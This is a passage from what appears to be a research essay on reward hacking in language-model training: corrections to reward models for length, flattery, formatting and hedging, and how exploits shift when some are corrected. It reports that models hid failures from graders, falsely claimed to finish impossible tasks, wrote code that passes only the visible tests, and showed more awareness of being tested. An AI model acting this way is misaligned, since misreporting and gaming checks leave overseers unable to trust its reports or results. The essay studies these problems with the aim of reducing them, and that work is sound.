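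Such an omission could be a rater exploit, because a grader who sees only the final report may score it higher if it mentions no failure. The GPT-5 system card warns that models can learn to trick fallible graders because doing so earns a high reward. One commentator, Mowshowitz, had the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at producing what an AI grader would like.

If so, it is an old exploit. While training GPT-5, OpenAI gave the reasoning version tasks that it could not complete, for instance by disabling its tools, and rewarded it for admitting this. The rates of deceptive answers were far lower than for o3, the previous reasoning model:

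| Test | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The GPT-6.2 result looks like a partial return of this fault, but the tests differ, so the rates cannot show how much of the earlier improvement was lost.

The two November findings could be connected. A model that training has discouraged from working around obstacles might instead stop and not mention them. That would be displacement, but showing it would require a matched run without the training against improper actions. The fall in improper actions is also uncertain, because *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card records more signs that Astra knew when it was being tested. The omissions probably belong in a history of rater exploits, but not as the next step after flattery, emoji and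 teasers, because they concern reports on work rather than conversational style, and no evidence links them to the corrections for tone.

### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

Other developers have published less about why their models' habits changed. Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick, for example, had a conspicuous style but no documented earlier correction that might have caused it.

Anthropic publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot, Claude, and these show which habits the company wanted to suppress. In July 2024 it told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to avoid filler such as "Certainly!" and "Absolutely!". In May 2025 it told Claude 4 not to begin a response by calling a question good, great or fascinating.

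The instructions do not establish that praise for the question replaced the filler, although both occur in the opening words of an answer. They do not show how often either habit occurred, or whether Claude praised questions just as often in 2024. An instruction can also hide a habit without removing the tendency behind it, as OpenAI's ban on goblins did in Codex, so anyone using the model without the instruction may still see the habit.

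### Who removed "delve"?

Word counts in published writing cover many more texts than user complaints do, but they reflect both the model's habits and its users' editing. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) compared word frequencies in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of those from 2024. "Delves" was among the words whose frequency had increased most.

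Ratings may partly explain why models overuse such words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) imitated the collection of preference data and found that participants systematically preferred versions of a text that contained certain overused words.

In *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), Geng and Trotta found that "delve" became much rarer in the abstracts of scientific preprints soon after people pointed it out in early 2024. "Significant", another word that ChatGPT favours, kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta suggest that some authors had begun to select or edit the model's output.

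Authors' edits could account for the whole decline. If a model puts "delve" in 10% of the abstracts it drafts and authors start deleting the word from half of those, the published rate falls to 5% even though the model has not changed. The difference between the two words fits this explanation, because authors would remove the word that had become embarrassing and leave the ordinary one. But a developer responding to the same publicity might also target only "delve".

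Giving the same prompts to dated versions of the model would separate these explanations. If an unchanged version still writes "delve" as often as before, users must be removing it, and if a newer version writes it less, the developer's changes contributed. OpenAI's goblin counts avoid this problem because they come from ChatGPT's responses before anyone could edit them. The rise of "significant" began before "delve" declined, so it is not a sign of displacement.

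### One habit, two histories

ChatGPT's offers of further help show why release histories cannot distinguish displacement from unmasking. OpenAI first announced a correction for teasers such as "If you want…" in March 2026, less than two weeks after it had toned down the reassurances. But GPT-5.2's sample answers already ended with such offers, and Surge AI's evaluators had called GPT-5's offers formulaic in 2025. This evidence suggests that the habit was unmasked, meaning that it was already present and people minded it more once more noticeable faults had gone.

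Starting the history in August 2025 suggests displacement instead. Surge AI's evaluators noticed that GPT-4o often lacked follow-ups, while GPT-5 regularly offered to draft a note or suggest a plan. These offers therefore seem to have become more common just when OpenAI began penalising sycophancy. Offers also please users, and the evaluators said they made GPT-5 feel like a better listener, but a sycophancy grader might not penalise them.

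Neither history has the necessary control. OpenAI may have rewarded offers directly, or the offers may have come from a different base model or new training examples. Complaints are also a poor measure of how often a habit occurs, because they depend on what users have learned to notice. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that Reddit users disagreed about whether AI had become less sycophantic, and asked whether the flattery was just harder to spot.

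Rerunning the old models on fixed prompts would show when the offers became common, and so whether users had overlooked them. To learn why the offers increased, OpenAI would have to train a version of GPT-5 without the sycophancy reward and count its offers.

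## Correcting many features at once and in repeated rounds

A developer who expects a length correction to make a model's answers more confident or flattering can correct all three features together. If an exploit nobody had listed remains, the developer can search the corrected model for new faults and repair it again. Both approaches should reduce displacement, but by how much depends on which exploits the developer leaves off the list and how training continues afterwards.

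### What a longer list changes

In the bell-curve model, removing several rewards changes an unlisted feature by the sum of the separate effects. Suppose length and formatting each earn a reward of 1, and β is 1. Confidence has a correlation of −0.3 with length and +0.3 with formatting. Correcting length alone raises confidence by 0.3, while correcting both features leaves it unchanged. A broad correction can therefore have smaller side effects than a narrow one. But if both correlations were −0.3, correcting both features would raise confidence by 0.6.

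Correcting a longer list of exploits is less reassuring if the developer trains the policy to the same distance from the reference model as before. Suppose the reward gives equal weight to nine uncorrelated features: true quality, seven exploits on the developer's list and one unlisted exploit. Before any correction, training shifts each feature by 1. If the developer corrects one listed exploit, the other eight features each shift by 1.06. If the developer corrects all seven, only quality and the unlisted exploit remain, and each shifts by 2.12. Correcting more of the listed exploits therefore increases the unlisted one more, although it increases quality by the same amount.

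### Training pairs for five biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected reward models for length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness by adding 500 to 1,000 training pairs per feature. To make each pair, they took a comparison in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer so that it had the feature. The reward model then learned to score the original preferred answer above the rewritten one.

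The preferred answer in each of these pairs had already won before the rewrite, so the added data associate jargon with worse answers. A reward model that did not overvalue a feature to begin with could end up penalising it rather than treating it as neutral.

The results fit that concern. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over four reward models. "Disagreement" is how often a reward model's choice differed from the majority of three human judges. The last column comes from reward models that received pairs for three features together.

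| Feature | Answers with the feature chosen | Disagreement, corrected alone | Disagreement, three corrected together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −17.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −15.1 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | – |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | – |

Before correction, the reward models chose structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often. Correction reduced both choices further, which increased the models' disagreement with people. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance, as is the decrease in disagreement for length.

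The joint correction is mildly encouraging because all three features improved and accuracy on RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%. The gains for vagueness and jargon were somewhat smaller than with separate corrections, but the joint training set had fewer examples of each. After joint training, the reward models still chose the longer answer 45% of the time, while people chose it 34% of the time.

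Bharadwaj and colleagues report the joint models' results only for the three features they corrected, so the models could have come to favour flattery or list structure more without the test detecting it. The models could also have come to favour confidence, because a reward model that learns to dislike vague answers may prefer specific claims whether or not they are true. Bharadwaj and colleagues judged the vagueness pairs themselves, so the largest improvement, which was on vagueness, rests on the least independent judgments. The experiment had one round of correction and no policy training.

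### Removing directions from the reward model

Fein and colleagues avoid retraining. A reward model converts a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and typically calculates the score as a weighted sum, w · h. To find the direction for hedging, Fein and colleagues average h over hedged answers, average it over the same answers without the hedge, and subtract one average from the other. They scale the result to length 1, call it p, and remove it:

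h′ = h − (p · h)p

For a weighted-sum score, this is the same as replacing the weights w with w − (w · p)p. The reward model can no longer use any information along p, including useful information. To correct several biases, Fein and colleagues first make the directions perpendicular to avoid subtracting any overlap twice.

The method nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging a correct answer. In the four newer reward models, hedging had lowered accuracy by 23 to 31 points, and after the correction the effect was within two points of zero. But the correction also weakened the models' preference for direct answers on questions they ranked correctly. They had preferred the direct version of the right answer to the hedged one in 85–100% of these cases, and afterwards did so in only 56–77%. On questions they ranked wrongly, most of the models had preferred the direct version almost as often before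 the correction, but the share fell further, to 13–61%. The corrected scores therefore better separate questions the models rank correctly from those they rank wrongly, which gives a policy more incentive to hedge selectively.

Results were more mixed for position bias, a preference for answers in a particular place in a list of options. On multiple-choice mathematics, the older DeBERTa model's accuracy varied with the position of the correct option, with a standard deviation of 27.7 points before removal and 4.3 after. For Skywork Llama 8B, the standard deviation stayed at about 7.7 points.

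Removing several directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%, and no model lost more than 1.9 points. The scores changed much more. For Skywork Qwen 8B, the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank from 10.7 to 5.5 after Fein and colleagues removed the length, position and hedging directions. Its accuracy stayed at 85.4%, even with a fourth correction for stated confidence.

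Fein and colleagues interpret the narrower gap as the removal of undeserved reward, but it also changes how strongly the reward influences training. Halving every difference between scores acts like doubling β, so all exploits would shrink for a reason unrelated to the correction. If the training algorithm rescales rewards to a fixed spread, the rescaling would roughly double the reward for any exploits that remain. Benchmark accuracy cannot reveal either effect because it depends only on which answer scores higher.

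### Where direction removal fails

The same method did not work on flattery. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction that separates agreeing with the user's suggested answer from disagreeing, then tested two situations. In the first, the reward model ranked the right answer first when it saw no suggestion, and the user suggested a wrong one. In the second, the reward model was wrong when it saw no suggestion, and the user suggested the right answer. The table shows how often each model favored the user's answer on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

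| Reward model | User wrong, before → after | User right, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 54.5% → 30.2% | 65.9% → 26.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |
| Allen Llama 8B | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |

The correction made the models ignore users, including users who were right. On school mathematics, it made the Allen model accept more wrong suggestions (89%, up from 76%) and fewer right ones (28%, down from 96%). Agreement is useful when the user is right, but a single direction for agreement does not represent whether the user is right.

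Fein and colleagues also found a bias that few people would think to list. Every reward model gave systematically higher or lower scores to some language models' styles. They scored 4,800 answers from 24 language models and estimated how characteristic each answer was of a particular model's writing by comparing its probability under that model with its probability under nine others. The rank correlations between these estimates and the reward scores averaged only about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual styles.

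They argue that no single global correction can remove this preference, because style is hard to separate from content and its effect varies between prompts. A developer could correct for length, lists and hedging and still reward answers that resemble one family of models. The correlations do not show that style causes the higher scores, since some of those models may write better answers.

### Seven attributes with a choice of edits

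Correcting a fixed list of features can waste effort on ones that hardly matter for a given set of prompts. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing corrections for each dataset from seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and flattery.

1. **Learn to recognise the attributes.** A small additional network compresses the reward model's internal numbers. Training ties one output to each attribute, using measured differences between answers and, for most attributes, deliberate rewrites. Another output absorbs changes that rewriting causes whatever the attribute.
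2. **Find an edit for each attribute.** The method finds the internal direction that varies with the attribute and reduces the final weights along it. It chooses the strength that changes scores most while costing no more than two points of accuracy on held-out comparisons.
3. **Choose edits for a new dataset.** The method ranks attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores. It applies up to four edits and checks the two-point limit after each one.

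A full-strength edit has the same form as Fein and colleagues' removal of a direction. The method differs from theirs in how it finds the direction, how strong it makes each edit and which edits it combines.

Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on three benchmarks. The first three columns show the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, as they allowed more edits. The last two columns show individual reward models on the style-conflict benchmark.

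| Maximum edits | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBiasBench | Style conflicts | Style conflicts, Qwen3 1.7B | Style conflicts, InternLM2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 15.7 | 16.4 | 16.3 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 17.7 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 18.5 | 20.8 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 18.0 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 17.4 | 13.0 | 20.1 |

On average, most of the gain came from the first two edits. This could be because only a couple of biases matter on each benchmark, because the edits overlap, or because the two-point limit leaves later edits little room. Results for individual models suggest that edits interfere with each other. A second edit cut InternLM2's gain by more than half before later ones restored it, and Qwen3's gain fell once the limit rose above three.

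The edits also affect attributes other than the ones they are named for. Applied alone, the flattery edit raised accuracy on the style-conflict benchmark, which concerns length and formatting, by 5 points on average and by 11.5 points for one model. "Flattery" therefore only loosely describes what the edit removes. On new data, the correlation between each output and its attribute averaged only 0.55.

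The benchmarks make it hard to tell a removed bias from a reversed one. The style-conflict set includes only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and that answer had no more formatting than the other, so a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. The hard pairs in RM-Bench also favour plain answers. The two-point limit gives some protection, because a reward model that always favoured short answers would do badly on ordinary comparisons.

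The policy results are therefore more informative. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models with GRPO, once with the original Mistral 7B reward model and once with the edited version, keeping everything else the same. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged their answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Reward | Quality, 1–10 | Needlessly wordy | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
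| Qwen3 4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The original reward made both policies wordier and slightly more sycophantic, and the edits prevented this without lowering quality. This result is one of the better ones for correcting several features together, but the differences in sycophancy amount to four and eight answers, and each policy had only one run per reward.

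Liu and colleagues also asked the judge to mark unsupported confidence, but they report results only for wordiness and sycophancy. Confidence was the feature that rose when Lamparth and colleagues penalized length, so results for it would have been the most useful check for displacement.

Some of the bias may survive the edits. When Liu and colleagues used best-of-N selection with the edited reward, the share of needlessly wordy answers from the Llama policy rose from 57% at N = 64 to 62% at N = 256. With the original reward, it rose from 72% to 74%. The increase with the edited reward is small enough to be noise, but stronger selection would also cause an increase if the edits had only weakened the reward for length.

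### Corrections that need no list of bad habits

Some methods try to keep only the information that makes an answer good. An *information-bottleneck* reward model, such as InfoRM, which Yuchun Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, must predict raters' choices from a compressed summary of each answer. Training penalizes the model for the information the summary retains, so details that don't help predict those choices should disappear.

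This can remove accidental associations, but it does not train the reward model to drop a bias that raters share. If people reliably choose the longer answer, length helps predict their choices enough to justify keeping it. Unusual summaries can also be a sign that a policy has begun to exploit the reward, even if nobody can yet identify the exploit.

Causal methods change the comparisons so that an irrelevant feature no longer predicts the winner. RRM, from Tianqi Liu and colleagues (2025), adds pairs in which one answer belongs to a different prompt. For example, a good answer to a prompt about exercise might be paired with an equally long and well-formatted answer about tax. Length and layout cannot explain why the first answer wins, so the reward model has to use the prompt to predict the winner.

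RRM suits features that look the same whatever the prompt, such as bullet points. It should be less effective against flattery, because an answer that agrees with the user's opinion about exercise clearly depends on the prompt. CROME, the method that slightly increased refusals of harmless requests, creates training pairs by varying the qualities that make an answer good, instead of starting from a list of biases.

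Liu and colleagues' comparison suggests that how a developer uses a list of attributes matters more than having one. They further trained the same five reward models with a version of RRM and, separately, with rewritten pairs for their named attributes.

| Method | Needs a list | RM-Bench, hard pairs | Style conflicts | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version of RRM | No | +4.2 | +4.8 | +4.6 |
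| Training on rewritten pairs | Yes | +2.0 | +4.2 | +3.5 |
| BiasReducer, up to four edits | Yes | +8.3 | +18.0 | +6.9 |

RRM did better on average than training on the named attributes, and BiasReducer did better than both. But BiasReducer had the advantage of seeing the benchmark's answers, without the preference labels, before choosing its edits. RRM lowered InternLM2's accuracy on the style conflicts by 1.8 points. All the methods in this comparison made a single round of corrections.

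### When two corrections take turns

The bell-curve model gives reason to hope that two corrections won't keep undoing each other indefinitely, provided that β stays fixed and each correction remains in place.

In the earlier example, length and confidence each have a reward of 1, and their correlation is −0.5. The developer cannot see these rewards, so in each round they adjust the reward for one feature until that feature returns to the reference model's level in the policy's answers.

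| Round | Feature corrected | Excess length | Excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Length | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Confidence | 0.38 | 0 |
| 3 | Length | 0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | Confidence | 0.09 | 0 |

The first correction causes displacement, since confidence rises by half. In each later round, the returning exploit is half as large as in the round before. In general, each round multiplies the exploit's size by the strength of the correlation between the features, so strongly correlated features take more rounds to settle.

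The cycle does not end if the developer trains to the original KL distance each time and these are the only two rewarded features. The returning exploit then has a size of 0.87 in every round, because the policy has no other way to earn reward at that distance. If true quality is also rewarded, the cycle ends, because quality takes up a growing share of the distance as the exploits lose their reward. The cycle is also no longer guaranteed to end if the developer measures a fixed audit set instead of the policy's answers.

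The hopeful case concerns two exploits that the developer already knows about. It says nothing about how many unknown ones remain.

### Searching for failures and repairing them

A developer can also use the reward model to find its own mistakes. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes a method called REFORM, which searches for good answers that the reward model scores too low and bad answers that it scores too high.

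REFORM starts with the 5% of training comparisons that are easiest for the reward model to rank, because earlier work suggested that these influence it most. A language model that follows the raters' preferences writes new good answers, and the search steers it towards ones that the reward model scores low. The search also steers a second language model, which follows the opposite preferences, to write bad answers that score high. REFORM keeps the answers that the reward model ranks wrongly, adds them to the training data with the correct ranking, and trains a new reward model.

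Choosing easy comparisons makes sense because Singhal and colleagues found that confident predictions tend to follow length, so the reward model may have learned its shortcuts from those comparisons. REFORM also found mistakes that a list of named attributes would have missed. When Pathmanathan and Huang asked a language model to vary such attributes, it found bad answers that were rated too high but largely failed to find good answers that were rated too low.

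They tested the method on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. When they made four kinds of surface change to the answers, such as adding length or repetition, the repaired reward models lost less accuracy on average than ordinary models or models trained with RRM. Accuracy on unchanged comparisons held up, as did the readability, usefulness and diversity of answers from policies optimised against the repaired reward models.

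Those checks are weak evidence about displacement, because a policy can become more confident or flattering while staying readable, useful and varied. The four surface changes were also chosen in advance, even though the search did not need a preset list. The labels depend on the models that write the answers. If the model that is supposed to write good answers produces a bad one, REFORM may train the new reward model to prefer it. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini and GPT-4 to check how often the answers matched their labels, and suggest that people could label the examples in practice.

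REFORM makes one pass of search and repair. The robustness tests show that the repaired reward model is less affected by certain changes, but they do not show what a second search would find. It might find a few remaining mistakes of the same kind, or just as many mistakes of a different kind, and the first repair would look equally successful in either case.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin et al., 2025) uses a stronger search, training a policy with reinforcement learning to find poor answers that a reward model overrates. Adding those answers to the reward model's training data made later RLHF more stable. If such a search eventually finds nothing, the reward model is robust to that searcher, but a different searcher, or a policy that tends to produce different answers, could still find more answers that it overrates.

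*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about repeated rounds. In iterated RLHF, the developer collects new comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrains the reward model and then resumes optimisation. In Zhang and colleagues' formatting experiments, by contrast, the reward model stayed the same across repeated DPO rounds, and formatting kept increasing.

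Wolf and colleagues found that over-optimisation, in which the reward rises while true quality stalls or falls, tended to decrease over successive rounds. The gains in quality also shrank. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies started from other points often failed to recover from over-optimisation in an early round. An exploit learned early can therefore persist after the reward that produced it is gone, as the goblins did in GPT-5.5.

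The decline favours the view that repeated correction converges, but it is not evidence that exploits run out. Wolf and colleagues measured the gap between the learned reward and a simulated ground truth, and that gap can shrink when the policy switches to a milder exploit. Any bias in the simulated ground truth also counts as quality, so a bias that human raters share could go unnoticed in every round. Gains may also be shrinking only because the policy is nearing the limit of what its size and training allow.

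None of these experiments could show that exploits had run out. To show that, researchers would have to search for exploits in each repaired reward model, using the same method and the same effort. They would have to train a new policy each time, check whether earlier exploits had returned, and separate new kinds of mistake from further examples of old ones.

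## Evidence that the exploitable habits are few

The evidence that exploits are few is indirect, and the first piece comes from what raters reward. If a few features explain most of raters' choices, there should be only a few for training to exploit.

### Predicting choices from 32 features

Most studies of rater exploits start with a feature the researchers already suspect, but *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) started with the pairs of answers that raters had compared. The researchers turned both answers in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to rebuild each difference from a few of 32 features, with an average of four per pair.

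For each feature, a language model read five pairs in which the feature was strong and wrote a label such as "uses emojis". The researchers kept a label only if it also matched the feature on other pairs.

They then predicted raters' choices from the features alone and compared the accuracy with that of a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The last column is the features' share of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

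| Dataset | 32 features | Reward model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes) | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM (contentious topics) | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment (varied values) | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit (upvotes) | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless answers) | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%. On the LMArena votes, 32 features do nearly as well as a three-billion-parameter model. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* (2025) applies the same approach to six datasets and reports that even fewer concepts, 5–10, account for much of the signal.

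Naming a feature can also make it easier to correct. LMArena voters disliked refusals, which lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, and they often chose a toxic answer instead. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, and its accuracy on other subjects did not clearly change. They did not train a policy on the new reward model, and such a policy might refuse harmless requests more often.

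The features miss a third of the reward model's improvement on average, and 70% of it on HH-RLHF. Most of the HH-RLHF shortfall comes from the embeddings rather than the small number of features, since the full embeddings reach only 0.647. Movva and colleagues suggest that some of the missing information concerns how well an answer fits its prompt, for instance whether it is correct. They also removed questions with objectively right answers, such as mathematics and coding. The result is therefore weak evidence about exploits that make a wrong answer look right.

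### Five rules for choosing an answer

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tried to compress raters' preferences into five written rules. A language model read 65 comparisons and proposed rules that might explain each choice. The method merged similar rules, tested how well each one predicted the choices and kept the best five. GPT-4o then used those five to judge 65 new comparisons.

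GPT-4o agreed with people 68.5% of the time with the rules and 72.6% without them. It scored well without the rules because its preferences already mostly matched the raters'. To test whether the rules could overcome those preferences, the researchers repeated the test with every label reversed. Agreement with the reversed labels rose from 26.9% without the rules to 66.4% with them.

The five rules may have produced that increase mainly by getting GPT-4o to pick the worse answer, since simply reversing all of its unaided choices scored 72.3%. The increase is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that five rules account for most of the signal. Findeis and colleagues similarly suggest that a few contrary rules may be enough to make a model reverse its preferences in general. They also warn that quite different sets of rules can fit the same data equally well, and that their method is very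 unlikely to find every harmful bias.

### Why predicting old choices is not enough

Both studies measure how many features are needed to predict choices between existing answers. A policy in training writes new answers, which may differ in ways the old ones did not.

A feature can help predict choices only if it varies among the answers in the data. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instructions but collected answers differently. PRISM used 21 language models, while Community Alignment prompted one model for four answers with "diverse values". The PRISM answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, and the Community Alignment answers mainly in content, such as whether they recommended eco-friendly options.

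Community Alignment also shows how the way answers are sampled can create a bias. Mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, even though 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues think this happened because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, such as a request for formal outfits. A reward model could learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant. Sampling answers differently could introduce another accidental association.

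Rare features are another problem, because they add little to average accuracy but can have a large effect after training. Zhang and colleagues used biased pairs equal to only 0.14% of the training data to create a preference for lists. Findeis and colleagues' method by default discards any rule that applies to less than 10% of comparisons, so it would probably have missed a pattern that rare.

The number of features also depends on how finely researchers divide them. When Movva and colleagues raised the limit from 32 features to 128, predictions did not improve, but the number of distinct features in Community Alignment rose from 24 to 72. Most of the preferences they found were specific to one dataset, so the total across all seven datasets is probably several times the number in any one of them. But many of the features are not exploits. People may prefer direct, relevant answers because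 those answers are better.

In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model gave reasons for preferring one answer to another and condensed them into 15 dimensions. These captured about 6% of the variation between AI answers, compared with 14–17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. The list therefore leaves out many ways a policy could change its answers, but most of those changes may earn no reward. Much of the variation is also probably just subject matter, since the answers compared were drawn independently from the whole collection.

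### A shared source for flattery and length

Exploits with different names might also share a cause, so correcting one could weaken several. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained one policy to find exploits and a small detector to recognise them from a reward model's internal activations. They studied three exploits: giving way when a user disagrees, excessive length, and code gaming, such as writing code that passes only the visible tests.

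A detector trained on flattery also detected length exploits, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75–0.77. Detectors scored 0.79–0.84 on the exploit they were trained on. They transferred poorly between code gaming and the other two exploits, with an AUC of only 0.55–0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The researchers then used each detector to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while they trained a new policy.

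| Detector trained on | Gives way to the user | Answer length, tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Flattery | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

The length detector reduced flattery almost as much as the flattery detector did. A policy trained to exploit either flattery or length also exploited the other more. If this pattern is common, developers have fewer separate problems than there are named exploits.

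However, the detectors may partly have learned to tell the policy's writing from the dataset's, because their examples of exploits came from a trained policy and their examples of good answers came from the original preference data. If so, they would penalise heavily optimised text in general, which would reduce flattery and length together. Beigi and colleagues removed one possible shortcut and found that the detectors still worked, but that shortcut concerned the direction of raters' preferences, not who wrote the text.

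The results for code gaming complicate the idea that exploits share a cause. Code gaming looked different from flattery inside the reward model, yet training a policy only on code gaming raised its flattery rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training only on flattery raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Training on one exploit can therefore strengthen another that a detector for the first would largely miss. A shared cause could make exploits easier to reduce together, but it could also produce forms that nobody has rewarded or looked for.

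Three exploits are also too few to show how many separate groups exist. Flattery may not belong to a single group, because Lamparth and colleagues found a link between endorsement and shorter answers, which is hard to reconcile with a common tendency towards long, flattering ones. Beigi and colleagues add that their method may not catch failures that come from the preference data, including any bias that raters share.

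### The names that keep returning

In 2023, researchers measured rater biases towards length, flattery and confident wording, and all three were still targets for correction in 2026. Findeis and colleagues found that raters favoured long answers, numbered lists and, in two of three datasets, definite positions without nuance. OpenAI's release notes repeatedly mention emoji, formatting and length. The next table compares the features in three later studies.

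| Feature | Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025 | Fein and colleagues, 2026 | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flattery or agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lists or other formatting | Yes | – | Yes |
| Confidence or hedging | – | Yes | Yes |
| Vagueness | Yes | – | – |
| Jargon | Yes | – | – |
| Position among options | – | Yes | – |
| Resemblance to one model's style | – | Yes | – |
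| Emoji and exclamation marks | – | – | Yes |

The features do overlap, but researchers mostly chose them before they began. Length is easy to count, and researchers need a familiar bias to compare a new method with older ones. Lamparth and colleagues note that the corrections they surveyed mainly target length, confidence and flattery. Five of the nine features in the table appear in only one study, and automated searches have found others that are on none of the lists, such as triple spaces between words.

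Methods that don't start from a list of habits give better evidence, and they still find familiar ones. Movva and colleagues found two preferences consistently across datasets, directness and structured formatting. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate rules from the data, but then picked out by hand the ones that looked like biases.

The two methods produce different lists, however. Movva and colleagues took the ten strongest features from each method on each of five datasets and tested them together. Of these, 34 of the 50 features from their own method and 21 of the 50 from the other still helped predict choices. The other method had missed LMArena voters' preferences for unsafe answers and for markdown. A few common exploits probably account for much of what raters overvalue, but which rarer ones researchers find depends on how they search.

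### Estimating how many remain

Ecologists use the number of species seen only once or twice in a survey to estimate how many species it missed. To apply these methods to exploits, a team would collect n findings, sort them into S kinds, and count the kinds found exactly once (f₁) and exactly twice (f₂).

The *Good-Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind:

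P(new) ≈ f₁ / n

If we remove one of the n findings at random, the chance that no other finding is of the same kind is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds the team found only once. The next finding is in nearly the same position as the one removed, so the chance that it is of a new kind is about f₁/n.

The *Chao1 estimate*, which Anne Chao introduced in 1984, gives the total number of kinds:

total ≈ S + f₁² / (2f₂)

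Suppose a search finds kind i an average of λᵢ times. If the findings are independent, the expected numbers of kinds found zero, one and two times are Σe^(−λᵢ), Σλᵢe^(−λᵢ) and Σλᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)/2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum is at most twice the product of the other two. If f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds found once and twice, the number of missing kinds is therefore at least about f₁²/(2f₂). This makes Chao1 a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

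Suppose a team has 100 findings of 12 kinds, with three kinds found once and two found twice. The estimated total is 12 + 9/4, or about 14 kinds, so roughly two are missing. The chance that the next finding is one of the missing kinds is 3/100, or 3%.

These numbers depend heavily on how the team sorts its findings. Suppose the team decides that five findings it had grouped as "odd formatting" are five different exploits. There are now 16 kinds, eight of them found once, so the chance that the next finding is a new kind rises to 8% and the estimated total rises to 32. Copying can make this chance look too low. If another 100 papers report length bias because earlier papers did, it falls to 1.5%, although nobody has searched anywhere new.

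Corrections also change what a search finds. In the original example, the seven most common kinds account for 93 of the 100 findings. Once the developer has corrected all seven, only the rarer kinds are left, and about 3/7 (43%) of the next findings would be new. This would happen even if the corrections had not strengthened any other exploit. A run of new discoveries after a correction is therefore compatible with a nearly complete list.

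Optimisation is a more serious problem because it changes how common each habit is. Suppose a habit appears in one of every 100,000 answers from the reference model and earns two points more than otherwise equal answers. A search of 1,000 answers has a 1% chance of including it. At β = 0.2, the ideal policy multiplies the habit's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so it appears in 18% of answers. Anyone estimating from the reference model's answers would have treated the habit as negligible.

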